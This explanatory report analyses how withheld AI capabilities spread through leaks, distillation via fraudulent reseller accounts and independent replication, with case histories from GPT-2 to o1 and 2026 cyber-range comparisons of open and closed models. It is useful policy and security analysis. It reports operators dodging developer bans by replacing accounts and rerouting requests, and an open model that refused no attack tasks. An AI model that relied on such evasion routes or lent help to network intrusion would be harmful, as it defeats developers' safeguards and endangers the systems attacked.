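A leak gives the recipient the exact model the developer meant to keep. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, and supplied the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a link to a copy. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights continued to circulate. Meta had reported that even the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. That version was small enough to run on a single graphics card, so anyone with suitable hardware could now use it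 without Meta's approval.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the French developer's older models. Each additional organisation that receives a model's weights could leak them, so giving defenders hosted access is safer than sending them a copy.

Outright theft is harder to study because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that no one has stolen a leading model. A thief avoids the whole cost of training but has to defeat the developer's security, which may take the resources of a state or the help of an insider.

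Buying access through an intermediary is much easier. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, but resellers do, using networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 such accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The US agencies also described developers sharing premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk.

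Some customers may not know whose model they are using. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

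Someone who buys access from a reseller avoids the developer's identity checks but still faces the model's refusals and classifiers, and loses access if the developer finds and closes the reseller's accounts. Resellers are also of little use for reaching a model that the developer offers to nobody, or only to a few vetted organisations, unless one of those organisations resells it. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that the leading American companies have had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse, because they must weigh prevention against easy access to their products. A company that wants millions of customers can't vet each one as thoroughly as it might vet 50 security firms.

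### How the routes combine

Someone who wants a withheld capability can pursue several routes at once and needs only one to succeed. Commey's model of substitutes gives a simple way to add the routes together. Suppose that route *j* produces an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ*ⱼ* per year, independently of the others. The chance that it has not succeeded after *t* years is e^(−λ*ⱼt*). Multiplying these chances for all the routes gives the chance that none has succeeded, e^(−λ*t*), where

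λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

The average wait is therefore 1/λ years.

Take three routes with invented rates: 1.5 a year for open release, 0.5 for independent development and 0.4 for distillation.

| Routes available | Total rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.4 | 5 months |
| Open release and independent development | 2.0 | 6 months |
| Independent development and distillation | 0.9 | About 13 months |
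| Independent development only | 0.5 | 24 months |

Stopping distillation completely would add only one month to the average wait, because another route would usually have succeeded first. Stopping open release would add about eight months. If open release had already stopped, ending distillation would add almost 11 months, so how much closing a route helps depends on how fast the other routes are. Closing a route that makes up a share *s* of the total rate multiplies the average wait by 1/(1 − *s*).

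The calculation assumes that the routes don't affect each other, which is often false. A company may distil an American model and then publish the result, so stopping distillation can also slow open release. Suppose it cuts the open-release rate in the example from 1.5 to 0.9. The total rate then falls to 1.4 and the average wait rises to about 8.6 months, a gain of more than three months instead of one. In March 2023, Stanford University researchers showed how easily routes can be combined when they trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The result behaved much like that OpenAI model in their tests. It cost less than $600, and anyone with the leaked weights could have done something similar.

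Dependence between routes can also make a measure less effective. According to the US agencies, when a developer blocked one path to its models, the distillers' systems automatically switched to another. If closing one route makes people try harder on the others, the rates for those routes rise and the simple sum overstates the gain from closing it.

Some events change several rates at once. A chip shortage, whether or not export controls caused it, would slow both independent development and large-scale distillation, while a published advance in training methods could speed up both. Commey's model assumes that no such common shocks occur. An open release also supplies everyone on the same day, so even if the average wait is five months, the capability may barely spread for months and then reach many people within a week.

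The rates also don't simply add when someone needs two things together. A person who needs both leaked weights and suitable hardware can't use the model until the later of the two arrives.

### Falling costs

The assumption of constant rates also becomes less realistic over time, because AI is getting cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and less than $60 in two. That rate is an assumption, but the price of reaching a fixed score on difficult science tests has fallen steeply in recent years.

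Those prices are for using a model, and training costs may not have fallen at the same rate. Cheaper use matters most to people who already have access to a suitable model but could not previously afford to run it for long. An attacker who once had to choose a single target might now be able to try hundreds.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown found that greater efficiency, which lowers the cost of training, has two effects. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone, including the companies with the most computing power, can train a better model with the computing power they already have (the performance effect).

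Suppose a new method makes training ten times cheaper. A group with $10 million can now train a model that would previously have cost $100 million. A leading company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $10 billion, if it could have been built at all. The smaller group can now reach a level it couldn't afford before, but the leader has moved ahead too.

Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that the largest investors will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They can then test for the danger and warn others before it spreads, so their decisions about release still matter. Discovering capabilities first doesn't give them permanent control, so governments also need to prepare for when the same capabilities are widely available.

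How much the leader's advantage helps depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, defenders with a better model may find and fix flaws before attackers with an older one can exploit them. For biological weapons, a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen remains just as dangerous unless people use the better model to improve defences, for instance by developing vaccines or detecting outbreaks sooner.

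## Withheld models and how soon they were matched, 2019 to 2025

The waiting times in the last section were invented, but the ones in this section come from real cases. Between 2019 and 2025, several developers announced a model but withheld its weights, and other people then built something similar. GPT-2 is the best-documented case and the one that both sides of the debate still cite.

### GPT-2

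OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had about 1.5 billion weights. It had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write several coherent paragraphs on most subjects. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

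OpenAI published a much smaller version instead, with 124 million weights. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI began calling this a "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), so it seems to have developed the plan as it went.

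OpenAI used the time to have outsiders study the unreleased model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist manifestos and Islamic State speeches, and found that the output largely kept to each ideology. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, and the next size down, half as large, scored 6.72. Because the smaller model was already public, this small difference was a direct but narrow measure of the full model's marginal risk, and OpenAI cited it as a reason to release the full model.

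Meanwhile, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, in May, and at first they also withheld its larger versions. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the full-size GPT-2 on 22 August 2019. They had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Google donated the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the collections they tried. OpenAI's full-size weights therefore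 had no public equivalent for 189 days, and for the last 75 days of the staged release anyone could download a substitute.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had trained his own copy of GPT-2 by June. He used Google's specialised chips for about a week and intended to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, including some at OpenAI. His copy was also poor. In his *Addendum* he reported that it scored 109.47 on one standard test, where lower is better and GPT-2 scored 8.63. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2 already in circulation, though he thought somebody could save computing power by using it as a starting point. He called his decision not to publish mostly symbolic, a way of establishing cooperation before someone built a copy that mattered. His case shows why claims of replication need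 checking, since he had matched GPT-2's size and hardware but not its ability.

### Did the staged release achieve anything?

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after press coverage in February, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not detect states or skilled criminal groups, and that motivated people could replicate the model whatever OpenAI did.

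The finding could mean either that staging prevented misuse or that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals. The second seems more likely, because no obvious wave of misuse followed the Brown students' release in August, which let anyone who could download and run a large model get around the staging.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, recorded a largely negative reaction from language researchers within a day of OpenAI's announcement that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model. Some accused the company of seeking publicity. Others defended it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that developers had to consider how people might misuse what they released.

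In August Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by similar models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it largely as a precedent, a reason that could hold even if GPT-2 was harmless. He said the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was producing one.

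The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected AI to advance in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports him saying that this expectation had played no part in the decision and that many security experts had thanked the company. He worried more that if developers treat every precaution that turns out to be unnecessary as a mistake, they will wait for overwhelming evidence of danger before taking the next one.

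Clark later concluded that someone can be right about what will happen and still badly misjudge when. By then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, a 2,500-fold fall from the Brown students' $50,000 in under five years.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon began selling supervised access to it, but kept the weights private. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traced how long others took to match GPT-3, which depends heavily on what counts as a match.

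Seven months after GPT-3, Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but did not announce it until December 2021. Meta produced the first successful deliberate replication, OPT-175B, after 23 months. *OPT* (2022), Meta's own paper, called it comparable to GPT-3, and Meta supplied the weights to researchers who applied. BLOOM, which anyone could download, came two months later. But in November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The LLaMA leak of March 2023 probably made one available, after 33 months.

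The main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding engineers with the right experience. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, and that Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B two years later. Better chips explain much of the difference. A volunteer group that tried to replicate GPT-3 could not get enough chips and settled for a much smaller model.

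That group was EleutherAI, which Leahy had co-founded in July 2020, a year after deciding not to publish his copy of GPT-2. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argued that OpenAI did over 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed that simply building a larger model would work. It also argued that safety researchers needed access to the weights of such a model. The history only partly supports the claim about damage. Well-funded companies followed the paper quickly, but EleutherAI did not match GPT-3 in those two years, although it knew the method.

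### DALL-E 2, AlphaFold 3 and o1

DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, had a much shorter lead. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list, with filters against images of public figures and other sensitive content. In May, Google described Imagen, a model of at least similar quality, and withheld it too. On 22 August, the start-up Stability AI published Stable Diffusion. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, noted that it resembled DALL-E except that Stability had "released the whole thing". Stable Diffusion often followed complicated requests less faithfully than DALL-E 2, but it ran on a good home graphics card. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that it lacked DALL-E 2's filters.

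Stability AI had also planned a staged release, starting with researchers, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The leak mattered little because Stability already meant to publish the weights within weeks. The public release may have mattered more, since OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks later, although OpenAI credited improvements to its safety systems for that decision.

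AlphaFold 3, a specialised scientific model, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without releasing the code or weights. They instead offered a website that allowed a few non-commercial predictions a day. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but it also said it wanted to protect Isomorphic's drug business. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

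The Chinese company Baidu released a competing model, HelixFold3, for academic use in August. The American start-up Chai Discovery followed in September with Chai-1, which placed drug-like molecules correctly in 77 per cent of cases on a standard test, against 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November and offered the weights to academics on request. Within days, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released a comparable model, Boltz-1, that companies could use as well. The *Nature* paper had included a detailed outline of the algorithm, which made the competing models easier to build.

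OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, which it introduced in preview on 12 September 2024. The model works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Customers could use it, but OpenAI hid the full reasoning and said little about the training except that it used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. DeepSeek offered a hosted preview of a similar model on 20 November and published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that allows almost any use. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for the finished version of o1. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and o1 scored 75.7. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so R1 may not have been developed entirely independently.

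### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. On 29 March 2024 the company showed examples and said it would give access only to a small group of partners, because of the risk of impersonation in an election year. A year later it had not released the tool to the general public.

Comparable tools were already available. The start-up ElevenLabs had opened its voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023, and within days 4chan users were using it to make celebrities appear to say offensive things. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Security researchers traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software. People with a suitable computer could also download XTTS, an open-weight model from 2023 that could clone a voice from a few seconds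 of speech.

Withholding Voice Engine can't have kept voice cloning from anyone willing to use those products. It may have kept a better or cheaper version from them, but outsiders couldn't test the tool to find out. OpenAI did avoid supplying fraudsters itself, which may be reason enough for a company to hold back a product even if doing so only slightly reduces total fraud.

### The elapsed times

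The table gives the number of months, to the nearest half month, from each model's announcement to the first comparable model from anyone and to the first comparable model with downloadable weights. It also includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released as a hosted model in March 2023 without disclosing its size or how it was trained.

| Original | Announced | First comparable model | First comparable open weights | Months to each | How good the match was |
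|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | Grover, May 2019 | OpenGPT-2, Aug 2019 | 3.5 and 6 | Similar on most text |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Gopher, Dec 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 (researchers only) | 7 and 23 | Gopher better, OPT-175B about equal |
| DALL-E 2 | Apr 2022 | Imagen, May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, Aug 2022 | 1.5 and 4.5 | Imagen at least equal, Stable Diffusion weaker on complicated requests |
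| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google), Dec 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), July 2024 | 9 and 16.5 | About equal on standard tests |
| Voice Engine | Mar 2024 | ElevenLabs, Jan 2023 | XTTS, 2023 | Both came first | No public comparison |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | HelixFold3, Aug 2024 | HelixFold3, Aug 2024 (non-commercial) | 3.5 and 3.5 | Close on most tasks |
| o1 | Sept 2024 | DeepSeek's preview, Nov 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | 2.5 and 4.5 | About equal in mathematics, slightly behind in science |

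The median wait for open weights, excluding Voice Engine, is a little over five months, and the reported match to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 took about half a year. But the list is a poor sample, so it can't establish that withholding a model usually delays a match by that long. Commey gives release dates for five models, including GPT-2 and R1, and warns that such a hand-picked set cannot show how often or how fast substitutes appear.

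### Why such lists mislead

A list of known cases can overstate how quickly withheld capabilities are matched, because quick matches make news and people remember them, while slow ones get little attention. A capability that nobody has matched has no elapsed time to enter in a table. Suppose developers withhold 20 capabilities, of which others match ten within six months and ten only after several years. A writer who remembers all the quick cases but only two of the slow ones will find that ten out of 12, or 83 per cent, were matched within six months, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

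Secrecy can make a model seem to have been matched later than it was. Anyone compiling this table in early 2021 would have found no equal to GPT-3, although DeepMind already had one. States and companies that copy a model for their own use may never announce it, so the date of the first public match shows only that a substitute existed by then.

OpenAI cited misuse as its main reason for withholding GPT-2 and Voice Engine, and as an important reason for withholding DALL-E 2. AlphaFold 3, GPT-4 and o1 had obvious commercial value, which gave their owners a reason to withhold the weights and their competitors a reason to spend heavily on catching up. Far fewer well-funded developers would try to copy a skill that is useful mainly for harm.

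Publishing the method probably shortened several of the waits. Rethink Priorities estimated that without the papers on GPT-3 and the research behind it, another developer would have needed about six months (plausibly one to 18) to discover something equivalent. OpenAI seems to have held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, and DeepMind seems to have held back the Gopher paper for nine. Cottier thought both delays slowed the spread of such models. GPT-4, whose method OpenAI kept secret, had no open equal for 16 months. But OpenAI was also secretive about o1, and DeepSeek released the comparable R1 less than five months later. DeepSeek's researchers at least knew from o1 that such a model was possible.

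Some capabilities have stayed exclusive for far longer. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system built by OpenAI, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a complex team video game. It then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public. OpenAI later described its methods in detail but never released the weights. By the end of 2025, more than six years later, no one appears to have published an equally strong Dota 2 system. The reason is probably expense rather than secrecy, because training had taken ten months on a very large number of processors and hardly anyone had a reason to pay for that again. A narrow, expensive and mainly harmful skill might spread just as slowly, unless it comes as a by-product of the general models that companies are already competing to build.

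## How far open models trail closed ones in 2026

By 2026 companies were publishing strong open-weight models so often that researchers could track the lag between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably. Before that, they had to rely on a handful of well-known cases. In cybersecurity, most estimates of the lag for 2026 fall between four and seven months.

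### How to calculate a lag

The calculation has three steps. Score the open model on a set of tests, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. If *s*(*m*) is a model's score and *d*(*m*) its release date, the lag of an open model *o* is

lag(*o*) = *d*(*o*) − the earliest *d*(*c*) among closed models *c* with *s*(*c*) ≥ *s*(*o*)

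In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using models released since May 2024. He used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, a lag of about six months. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

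An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. If no better open model had appeared in the roughly 100 days between the two releases, the lag would have grown to about 195 days before dropping to 64. Lags measured on release day understate how far behind open models usually are.

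A particular closed model can also go unmatched for much longer than the current lag. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, but by then GPT-4 had gone more than 16 months without an open equal. The lag was short because Llama had reached a level that closed models had only just attained, well after GPT-4. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long that model will go unmatched.

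Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. The average gap in score was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The most likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or tune their models to that style of question. If so, estimates based mainly on public tests understate the lag.

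### The AI Security Institute's study of hacking skills

The general lag between open and closed models is a poor guide to how soon one dangerous skill becomes freely available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cybersecurity skills of leading models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first analysis of the gap between open and closed ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

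The study had two parts. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, taking compiled programs apart to see how they work, and breaking weak encryption. A technically trained person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight needed an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

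The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. AISI described one in detail, "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on this test.

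Open models therefore seem closer to closed ones on short tasks than on long attacks that a model must plan and carry out alone. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Better planning could come from general progress in AI agents, even if a developer never trained its model to hack.

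The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but they won't get it past a step it never completes.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, though well below the strongest closed US models. Neither assessment could show whether open models would soon catch up with the newest closed ones. In April 2026, AISI had measured some of its largest jumps in hacking skill, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its July results did not predict how long open models would take to make the same jumps.

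### Catching up with Claude Mythos

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also a closed model, came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April 2026. At the end of the month, AISI reported that it had completed "The Last Ones", which no earlier model had done, in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. That difference could easily be chance, because a model that succeeds twice in ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

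The gap looked wider in May, when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the range in six of ten runs and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to people comparing different versions of Mythos. Some published scores belonged to an early internal version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a stronger one. Mythos and GPT-5.5 also both scored near the maximum on several tests, which were too easy to show a difference between them. After combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that the stronger version was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible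 range of three to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead.

That lead was in exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence for a lead in finding flaws was much weaker. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code already singled out may be easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result does not prove that the small models were equally good. But a usable open substitute for some of this work may have existed on the day Anthropic announced the model.

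A user whom Anthropic turned away could use GPT-5.5 as a substitute, but still had to get past OpenAI's account checks and safeguards. Someone who wanted to avoid such controls altogether needed an open model, and in July the best new open model was far behind closed ones.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights. The model scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, their test of 41 Chrome flaws. That was far below the leading US models' average of 76.2 per cent but above GLM-5.2's 24.4 per cent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

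The gap was widest at the most dangerous stage. The leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten runs, which may be enough for a persistent attacker, and it did so only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

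Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3 in August. In the company's own tests, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test built on known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench. The ExploitBench result is probably more informative, because Epoch AI had already judged that CyberGym scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

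Epoch AI's index supports a more modest view of GLM-5.3. In October it gave the model 160 points for cybersecurity, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview (165). From these scores, Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 appears to be the Zhipu model that an American developer likened to Mythos Preview in September, but the index suggests it was close, not equal. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of five points may not be reliable.

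### The December comparison

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match a released Mythos model in AISI's tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed comparably on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones, and that neither completed the hardest range. The institute concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held" since July, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download had risen.

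Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results.

| Range | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus and other basic protections; the model starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 runs; step 20 of 23 on average | Finished 2 of 10 runs; step 19 on average |
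| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines; the model starts outside, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none; step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | A network in which a security review had found no way in | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

The numbers are too small to show that either model is better, but they are good evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro can sometimes break into a network with ordinary protections, at a cost of about $42 per successful run. The tests did not cover exploit development, the skill in which Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in July and Mythos Preview had stood out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still trail Mythos 5 in that skill.

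Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's servers about four and a half months later, and anyone could download it after almost five. On Raschka's general index, the same model was only 64 days behind at that point. Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), which may explain some of the difference.

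The five-month estimate could also be too low. The lag is measured from the earliest closed model that was as good as the open one. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new ranges, the lag was about seven months.

Several closed models remained ahead. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range, and Faisal reports that they did so in every run they completed. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171, 11 points above GLM-5.3. The step from Mythos 5 to these models is large in practice, because it is the difference between breaking into a network with known weaknesses and breaking into one its reviewers believed was secure. AISI expects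 open models to reach that level during 2027.

### What the figures leave out

All these lags start when a developer releases a closed model. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a company tests a model internally for three months before release and an open model matches it four months after release, the published lag is four months, but the company has had seven months' notice of what is coming. The four months matter more for outsiders who want to misuse the model, unless somebody steals or leaks it first.

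Weak elicitation biases the figures in the other direction, making open models look further behind than they are. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better instructions and tools or extra training. AISI did not try to optimise the open models in its July study and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A skilled group that fine-tuned an open model for one kind of attack could get more out of it, and the model's lag for that attack would then be shorter than the published figure.

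The testers also switched off the safeguards on closed models to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers of Anthropic or OpenAI get the versions with safeguards. The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot offered refused none of AISI's attack tasks, so the institute did not need to modify or trick it. For an attacker who can't get vetted access to Mythos 5 or defeat the safeguards on Fable 5, the open model may already be more useful for some attacks, even though it trails in tests.

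The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The December ranges added antivirus software and other protections, but nobody monitored the network or responded to the intrusion, and two of the three contained a route that the designers had planted. Open and closed models faced the same conditions, so the easier conditions affect the comparison between them less than they affect estimates of how often a real attack would succeed. The comparison could still miss a difference if the better closed models are also better at avoiding detection.

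When a model is trained by distillation, its lag on general tests can understate how far it trails in hacking. If The Decoder is right that distillers miss the advanced hacking skills that Anthropic's classifiers block, a company could close most of the gap on ordinary tests while staying far behind on the skills that worry governments. Kimi K3 fits that pattern. It was about three months behind on the general index but could not complete any full exploit in July.

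An open model can also do harm while it still trails the best closed ones. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, although Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Whether a model can carry out a particular attack depends on its absolute skill, so a constant six-month lag offers less protection each year as open models improve.

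Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret than test scores. In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. In October so many critical software flaws came to light that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, linked this to the risks of AI models starting to materialise, but was encouraged by the extra people and money going into repairs. Disclosed flaws are not attacks, and a wave of disclosures could mean that defenders are finding flaws before criminals do. The disclosures also don't show how much of the work involved open models rather than closed ones.

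## What control remains after weights are published

Once Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could no longer decide who used them or how. Nearly all the influence a developer still has over misuse at that point comes from choices it made before release, such as what to leave out of the training data and how to test the model.

### What the developer loses

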